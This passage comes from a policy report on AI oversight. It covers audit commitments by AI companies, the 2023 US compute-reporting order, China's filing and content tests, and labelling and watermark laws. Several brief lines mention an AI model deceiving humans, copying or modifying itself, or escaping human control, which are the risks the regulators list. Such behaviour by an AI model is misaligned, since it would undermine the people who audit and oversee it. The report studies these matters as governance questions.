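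Under the accord, the results go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publication. Companies can be more open if they choose. METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reserved the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. He ruled out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An auditor could reduce the harm from redactions by saying publicly how much the company removed and whether the removals affected the conclusions.

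### Whether such audits are feasible

Desai argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality because there is no agreed standard. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter requirements for assessors. But Krywko also found that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

Auditors can build on existing methods. The AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and the organisation AIUC recently combined SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such methods should work for checking who can access a model's weights or whether engineers repaired a known fault. They are less suited to establishing whether a model is aligned, because researchers do not have reliable tests for that. Audits of ordinary controls are therefore feasible now, but an auditor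 who certified a frontier model as safe would be promising too much.

Finding qualified people is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and AI developers want to employ many of the same experts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. For instance, an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's models, is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that the spouse joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models. Both the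 concern and the reply are reasonable, so it would help to have several evaluators with different backgrounds and funding sources.

The shortage need not prevent companies from meeting the December deadline. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, and presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors. But even if the agreements satisfy the accord, they fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

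The deadline applies only to hiring the auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for them to finish. An audit without a deadline could end after the company has replaced the model being audited. Regular short reports would be more useful than one long one, and the companies could agree to them without new rules.

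There is also no stated penalty for missing a deadline. The leaders of the task force warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate repairs, but specified no consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises would therefore run some legal risk, but one that openly missed a deadline probably would not.

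### The case for and against promises

Companies can make promises much faster than Congress can pass a law. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies on 12 September 2026. The six companies signed the accord 17 days later, and by mid-October METR was starting work inside Anthropic. By contrast, the senators' 2023 licensing framework never became law.

Promises are also flexible. Wang and colleagues note that they let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than reducing legal risk, and follow the same practices in several countries. This flexibility matters particularly for audits, because a law passed in 2026 would have had to set a standard before anyone knew which methods worked. Six companies with different auditors could provide evidence about that, but only if outsiders can compare the results, and the accord does not require companies to publish them.

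Supporters of the current policy add that the developers know most about their own models. A White House official told Curi that the companies understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires and are free to slow their models down if they think the situation is so dire. Each company can do this, but competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. A promise by all the leading developers would reduce that problem if they trusted each other to keep it, which is difficult when nobody can check.

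Finally, promises can be a step towards law. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Several bills before Congress also provide for outside checks. A requirement that the main companies already meet would be easier to pass and cheaper to obey.

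But promises can also take the place of a law. When the accord was signed, Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, as Basu reported. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will have reduced the pressure for legislation. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a public commitment can give the impression of serious action while the company changes nothing. Governments have nevertheless kept relying on voluntary measures, including the safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 and Trump's June 2026 order asking developers for early access to their models.

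Promises may also have the least effect on the companies that most need to change. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored highest on the 2023 commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the promises mainly described what careful companies were already doing and had little influence on the rest.

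Some of these weaknesses could be corrected without a law. Each signatory of the accord could publish its auditor's name, the standard used, the scope of the audit and a summary of the findings. Outsiders could then compare the companies, which they could do only crudely with the 2023 commitments. But publication would not bind a developer that refuses to sign, or stop a developer from releasing a model despite a bad audit.

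## Reporting above a computing threshold: the 2023 US order

Besides seeking promises from developers, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of very large models to report on their training, security and test results. A model was covered if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. The order lasted less than 15 months, but the debate over whether computing thresholds work has continued because the European Union and California also use them.

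### What developers had to report

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for weights) that could be very good at tasks that threaten security, the economy or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The general threshold would probably not have covered these models. In 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, found no publicly disclosed biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

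A company had to tell the department about:

- training that was planned or under way, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any red-teaming results on biological weapons, software flaws, tools for influencing events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

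Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Training runs use only part of the maximum, but at 40% a cluster of this size could still train a covered model in about a month.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries important to national defence, so Biden did not need a vote in Congress. The reporting section did not give the department power to stop a training run or a release.

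### The quarterly rule and the revocation

The department sent a compulsory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau by email of any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months. A run planned for August, for example, would have to appear in the notification due on 15 April. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing notifications.

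The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, which is very little for a company that can afford such a model, so the reporting burden was a weak objection to the rule. The rule's value to the public was also limited, because the bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

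The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

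No known model had crossed the general threshold by then. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still found none in February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI considers the first model to cross it. Because the order also covered planned training, the government could have learned about a run like Grok 3's before the public did. The reports were confidential, so it is impossible to say whether they led officials to do anything.

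### Calculating training compute

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used.

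The two examples below have the sizes of Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| 6 × N × D | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| EU threshold (10²⁵) | Below | Above |
| US threshold of 2023 (10²⁶) | Below | Below |

The larger model would have had to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold. It passes the EU threshold for models that may pose "systemic risk", which brings duties such as evaluating the model.

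By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and 22 others that might have been. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

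The real numbers in late 2026 are uncertain because, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes, developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch AI then has to infer compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model with an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵, such as Claude 3 Opus, could therefore be below the EU threshold. A government that can demand the figures from the developer does not have to rely on such estimates.

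### The case for using compute

Because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will need before training it, a threshold can give a government months of warning. It also covers models that a company plans to use only internally.

Large training runs are also hard to hide, at least for newcomers. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken OpenAI at least 200,000 chips for about three months. A run of 10²⁶ would then need at least 20,000 chips for the same time, too many for an unknown company to buy or rent without anyone noticing. A leading developer could hide such a run much more easily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, so the run would occupy little more than 1% of it. In that case,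 the authorities would have to rely on the company's records or on employees who speak up.

The threshold also spares most small firms. The bureau described all the companies it expected to cover as "well-resourced".

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a questionable measure of risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concede that some of these points are relevant but think the criticism misjudges what thresholds are for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", yet supports using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny. It matters little if a first filter catches some harmless models when the only consequence is a report. Missing dangerous ones is more serious, because nobody will look at them more closely.

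### Better training methods

How soon a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 10²³ three years later, which many companies could afford. It would still take more than 10²⁵ at the twofold rate, but less than 10²¹ at the fiftyfold rate.

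Other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by giving more weight to some levels of ability than others, while the median of the same data is 16-fold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

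Gains in training efficiency may be smaller for developers with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper extrapolates from small experiments to the size of real models, but if it is right, a small company cannot match a large one's efficiency just by copying its methods.

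Some small companies have nevertheless become very efficient. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Its training run cost about $0.5 million and used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly half as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. This is some 60 times below the EU threshold and 600 times below the US one. By the same figures, the DeepSeek model used around 8 × 10²⁴ operations, also below both thresholds. Base models need further training to become useful assistants, but that training would have to be enormous to bring Magic's total up to either threshold.

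Progress also seems to have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. Their error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this, but if better methods explain much of it, estimates based on earlier years are too low.

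### Reasoning and distillation

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

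Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The formula above leaves out this part of training, but the rule proposed in 2024 counted it towards the 10²⁶ operations, so a well-drafted threshold can include it. However, no training threshold can cover the computing a model does while people use it, which also improves its results.

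Reasoning also changed how companies use their computing power. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, gave a smaller model much more of this later training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, used less than that and would not have come under Biden's order. This example is more damaging than Magic's because OpenAI is the kind of company the order was meant to cover.

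Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and give it much of the large one's ability with far less compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed 3% of the compute. A law could close part of this gap by adding the large model's compute to the small one's. That would work when one company trains both models, but a company that secretly copies a competitor's model through the competitor's public service is unlikely to report it.

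### Raising, lowering or replacing the threshold

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly, but there are good arguments for both lowering and raising the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), like Anderljung and colleagues before it, argues for lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The argument for raising it is that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

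Whether a government should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To watch for new dangers, which tend to appear first in the most advanced models, it can raise the threshold as the frontier moves. It could cover only models trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest one, which would keep the number at about 15 a year. With Grok 4 as the largest, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered, though it would be no less dangerous than before. To keep track of every model with a known dangerous ability, the government would have to lower the threshold, eventually far enough to cover university laboratories and small start-ups. It could manage short reports on 300 models, but probably couldn't test all of them thoroughly.

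A second fix is to add a test of revenue or company size, as California does in its definition of a large developer. Revenue is easy to check, is a fair way to decide who can bear expensive duties, and remains a usable test as training methods improve. But it measures the company rather than the model, so it would exempt an efficient start-up like Magic and a well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything. Spending on AI research would be a better measure for the laboratory, but not for the start-up.

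The third option is to base the threshold on tested capability, which is closer to the danger itself. Trump's June 2026 order does this with a classified benchmark for "covered frontier models", though the Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary. Capability tests can catch efficient, distilled and reasoning models if testers give them enough time to reason. But the tests cannot give warning before training, and a developer that must run them to find out whether it is covered has a reason not to test thoroughly.

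A reporting rule would therefore work better if it used both compute and capability. Developers would report early when they planned a training run above a compute threshold. They would also report any model that matched a covered model on standard tests, however little compute it had used. Small developers can afford standard tests, and outsiders can repeat them on any publicly available model. For models used only internally, the government would still depend on the compute threshold and on developers' reports.

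## China's filing and content-testing rules

In August 2023, China began requiring a security assessment and a government filing for generative AI services that could influence the public. These requirements depend on how a company offers a model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. They went further than Biden's later order, which made developers report on their models but did not stop them from releasing any.

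### Which services have to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A bank can therefore give its staff a chatbot without filing it, and a developer can use a new model internally indefinitely. The measures do not mention publishing model weights, although Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs.

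The assessment and the filing apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define this phrase, which comes from older Chinese internet rules. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that it generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products for businesses.

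If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. A leading app store also removed nearly 100 apps on 31 July 2023 that offered ChatGPT services without the permits required under earlier rules, according to a law firm's analysis, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023).

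### A softer final text

The CAC published a draft in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The final text, which was less strict, followed three months later.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
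| Research without a public service | No stated exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Providers must demand real identity information | Providers must sign agreements with registered users |
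| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but authorities can suspend the service |

The change on accuracy mattered most. No developer can guarantee that a language model's output is true, so the draft, read literally, would have made every chatbot illegal. The final text also encourages the use of generative AI "in each industry and field" and gives development and security equal emphasis. The CAC issued it jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry and the main economic planning agency. Promoting industry is part of their job, so they probably pushed for some of the changes.

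The ban on subversive, separatist and other prohibited content remained almost unchanged, so the government made compliance easier without giving up political control. Limiting the filing duty to certain services also changed less than it appears on paper, because officials interpret the limit broadly.

### How a provider files

A provider usually starts by filing its algorithm, an older duty that Bit Wise describes as largely a formality. The filing of the model itself is harder. Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out six steps:

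1. The provider contacts the CAC's provincial office and receives a form.
2. It prepares the documents, including its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for annotating training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It assesses the model, writes a report and sets up test accounts, some with its content filters and some without.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the provider revises the documents or the model and tries again.
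6. The national CAC carries out its own review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the provider start over.

The unfiltered accounts let officials see how the model itself behaves, which they could not learn from testing the public product. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a shorter procedure called registration. Registration requires no assessment report, and the local office handles it.

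Scholars disagree about whether the filing requirement amounts to licensing. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes firms as merely registering their assessments with local offices, with Matt Sheehan, who writes that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for new models. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company could file up to ten working days after launch, but officials test generative models before launch and may demand several rounds of retraining. The filing works like a licence because a public chatbot cannot lawfully launch without a filing number, although a provider never formally fails and can always try again.

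### The test questions

The test that providers run on their own models comes from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers. Its text, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), names Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek companies among its drafters. Both versions list 31 risks:

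- eight violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and loss of privacy
- two failures in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

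The provider writes three banks of questions and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

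The question bank for testing whether a model's answers are safe must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 850 and 280 questions, so the 17 risks get three quarters of the questions that must cover specific risks. The provider can divide the remaining 870 of the 2,000 required questions as it likes.

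A model that refused every question would do well on the first two tests but fail the third, which checks whether it answers questions about China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as topics such as gender and health. A chatbot therefore has to answer ordinary political questions without saying anything prohibited.

A provider also may not train on a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the finished dataset, at least 96% must be acceptable.

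In a hypothetical example, human reviewers find 930 of 1,000 chatbot answers (93%) free of the listed risks, and software approves 915 of another 1,000 (91.5%), so the model passes the first test. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it must refuse (97%). But it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%), many of them harmless ones about Chinese history. The limit is 15 (5%), so the model fails.

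The company retrains the model to refuse less often. The new version refuses 12 of the harmless questions, but it fails because it refuses 282 of the forbidden ones, three fewer than required. A third version passes, refusing 14 harmless questions and 287 forbidden ones.

A model can pass this test and still do very badly on one risk, because the 90% mark applies to all the risks together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and answering every one badly lowers the model's score by only 2.5 percentage points. The company also writes its own questions, and the standard doesn't forbid drawing a second sample after a bad result. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of harmless questions has more than a one-in-four chance of passing on any single draw.

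The officials' own tests are therefore the more important check, but the CAC does not publish them. The people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that these tests focus on content. GB/T standards are formally recommendations. Introducing its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely.

### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

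None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. Bomb-making instructions might count as prohibited content, but the standard contains no test of whether a model could actually help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that controlling information is the government's top priority, and notes that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for other risks.

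TC260-003 covered the larger dangers in one sentence, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no questions or pass marks for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, discusses misuse for weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of human control. The framework is guidance, however, and providers do not have to pass a test under it to get a filing number.

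The rules that took effect in July 2026 instead cover AI services that interact with users as a human would. That same month, the economic planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Such a law could require testing models for weapons or hacking skills, which the filing standard does not.

### Speed and scale

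The number of filings has grown every year. The table combines figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed in total | Apps registered in total |
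|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

An average of about 20 services a month completed the filing in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. The regulator had found the early volume hard to manage. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was considering full reviews only for high-risk models, and in August 2024 its head promised to simplify the process. The shorter procedure for apps must have reduced the regulator's workload, since 955 products did not need a separate full review.

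No official figures exist for how long a filing takes. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, gives a rough estimate of three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration. Some products wait much longer. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but got approval in China only in July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Finding those partners may have caused part of the delay.

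Even three months is a long time for a constantly updated model. After an important update, the standard requires only an internal reassessment. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and just one change to an existing filing. Some companies may file new versions as new services, but most updates probably reach the public without another national review. This is tolerable if an update makes a chatbot slightly ruder, but it would be a serious gap if the update taught the model to find software flaws.

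The wait has not prevented mass adoption. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year earlier (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). Nobody knows how many it would have had without the filing rules. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may turn to business customers or launch abroad first, and such effects do not appear in the filing figures.

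The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate or use the figures to judge how well the system filters out bad products. Many products also break the rules after launch or ignore them from the start. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that violated the rules, over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. China needed this large enforcement effort even though it required permission before launch and already controlled app stores and access to foreign websites.

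China's experience weakens the objection that no authority could review so many models before release, but China is testing for a danger that is comparatively easy to detect. Officials know which statements they want to prevent and can recognise one in a single answer, and a provider can correct a mistake by blocking a phrase. A 90% pass mark is workable under those conditions. It would be far too low for a model that might help design a pathogen, because one useful answer could be enough to cause harm. Testing such a model would also require scientific expertise and much more time.

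The filing system could still help with such dangers, because officials already get unfiltered access to each model before its public release. They could use this access to test a few of the most capable models for weapons knowledge or hacking skills, and keep using the existing questions for other services. To cover models that developers use internally before release, China would also have to end its exemption for internal use.

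## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Labels and watermarks are applied to each text, picture or recording that a model produces, whereas China's filing rules require testing before a service launches. At the White House in 2023, a group of companies promised to develop such marks for sound and images. China, the European Union and California have since made some marks compulsory.

### Visible labels and signed metadata

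The software or the publisher adds a visible label, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture, which the audience can read without a tool. The EU offers a free "AI" icon, with variants that add "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, variants with explanatory text were clearer and easier to notice, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. Cropping a picture can easily cut off a visible label.

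The main standard for signed metadata, which is attached to a file, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and works in four steps:

1. The software that makes the file writes a record of which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record.
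3. It signs the record with the company's secret key.
4. A checking program confirms the signature and recalculates the hash. If either fails to match, somebody has changed the file or the record.

The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the file. A screenshot, for instance, is a new file without the old record. A valid signature also proves only who made a statement about the file, so a careless or dishonest signer can still sign a false one.

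### How a text watermark becomes detectable

A watermark in a picture is a set of tiny changes to the pixels, and a watermark in text is a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. Normally a random number determines which word the model uses, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match it.

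In a simple text watermark, a secret key sorts all possible next words into two equal groups, green and red, and does so again after every word. A person who does not know the key uses green words about half the time. The watermarked model favours green words when several words would fit, so perhaps 60% of its words are green.

| Words checked | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | Odds of finding at least that many by chance |
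|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 | 400 | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |

The share of green words is the same in every row, but chance is a less likely explanation for it in a longer text. The typical chance deviation is half the square root of the number of words, which is about 7 words in a 200-word text and 14 in an 800-word text. An excess of 20 green words in the shorter text is therefore nearly three times the typical deviation, while an excess of 80 in the longer text is nearly six times.

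A university that treated 120 green words in 200 as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse about 2,800 of every million human authors. It would also miss almost half of the watermarked passages, because they average 120 green words and many fall just below that. A higher threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more watermarked passages.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It does not favour particular words overall, because its key only replaces the usual source of randomness in how the model chooses words. The watermark is easier to detect in longer passages and harder to detect in factual statements and computer code, which leave the model fewer choices.

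### Three marking laws

The table compares China's labelling measures, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Text, images, sound and video | Images, sound and video |
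| Who must add hidden marks | Providers of AI services, in the file's metadata | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than a million monthly users |
| Who must add visible labels | Providers, if the content could mislead the public; users must declare AI content they post | Organisations that publish deepfakes, or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | Nobody, but providers must offer users a label |
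| Duties of online platforms | Check for marks and label posts | None under Article 50 | Show information about origin from January 2027 |
| Penalty | No separate fine; authorities apply other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

Two of these laws started later than planned for some or all providers. California's legislature amended its act in October 2025 to move the start from January to August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that a 2026 EU amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave existing systems four extra months to meet the marking requirement. The amendment did not postpone the start for new systems.

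China regulates AI-generated content from creation to distribution. A binding national standard sets details such as label size, which for a picture must be at least 5% of its shortest side. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden mark. They label a post as AI-generated if they find the mark, as possibly generated if there is no mark but the user declares the content AI-generated, and as suspected if they have neither but detect traces of AI. A provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks, but the user then becomes responsible for labelling it and the provider must keep records for at least six months.

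The EU law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how to meet this requirement. Images, sound, video and documents such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA meets the code's criteria for the metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

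Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks, and the marks should survive ordinary changes such as compression, screenshots, and printing followed by scanning, but the code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks. China's content tests require a score of at least 90%, and a comparable minimum in the code would let authorities reject a watermark that rarely works.

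The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show each authority that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list does not include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

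The duty to label content visibly under Article 50 has wide exceptions. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The duty also doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who posts a deepfake of a neighbour as a private joke therefore doesn't have to label it, though other laws may forbid the post.

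California's fine is small for a large company. A single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, whereas the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €100 billion up to €3 billion.

### SynthID and other company schemes

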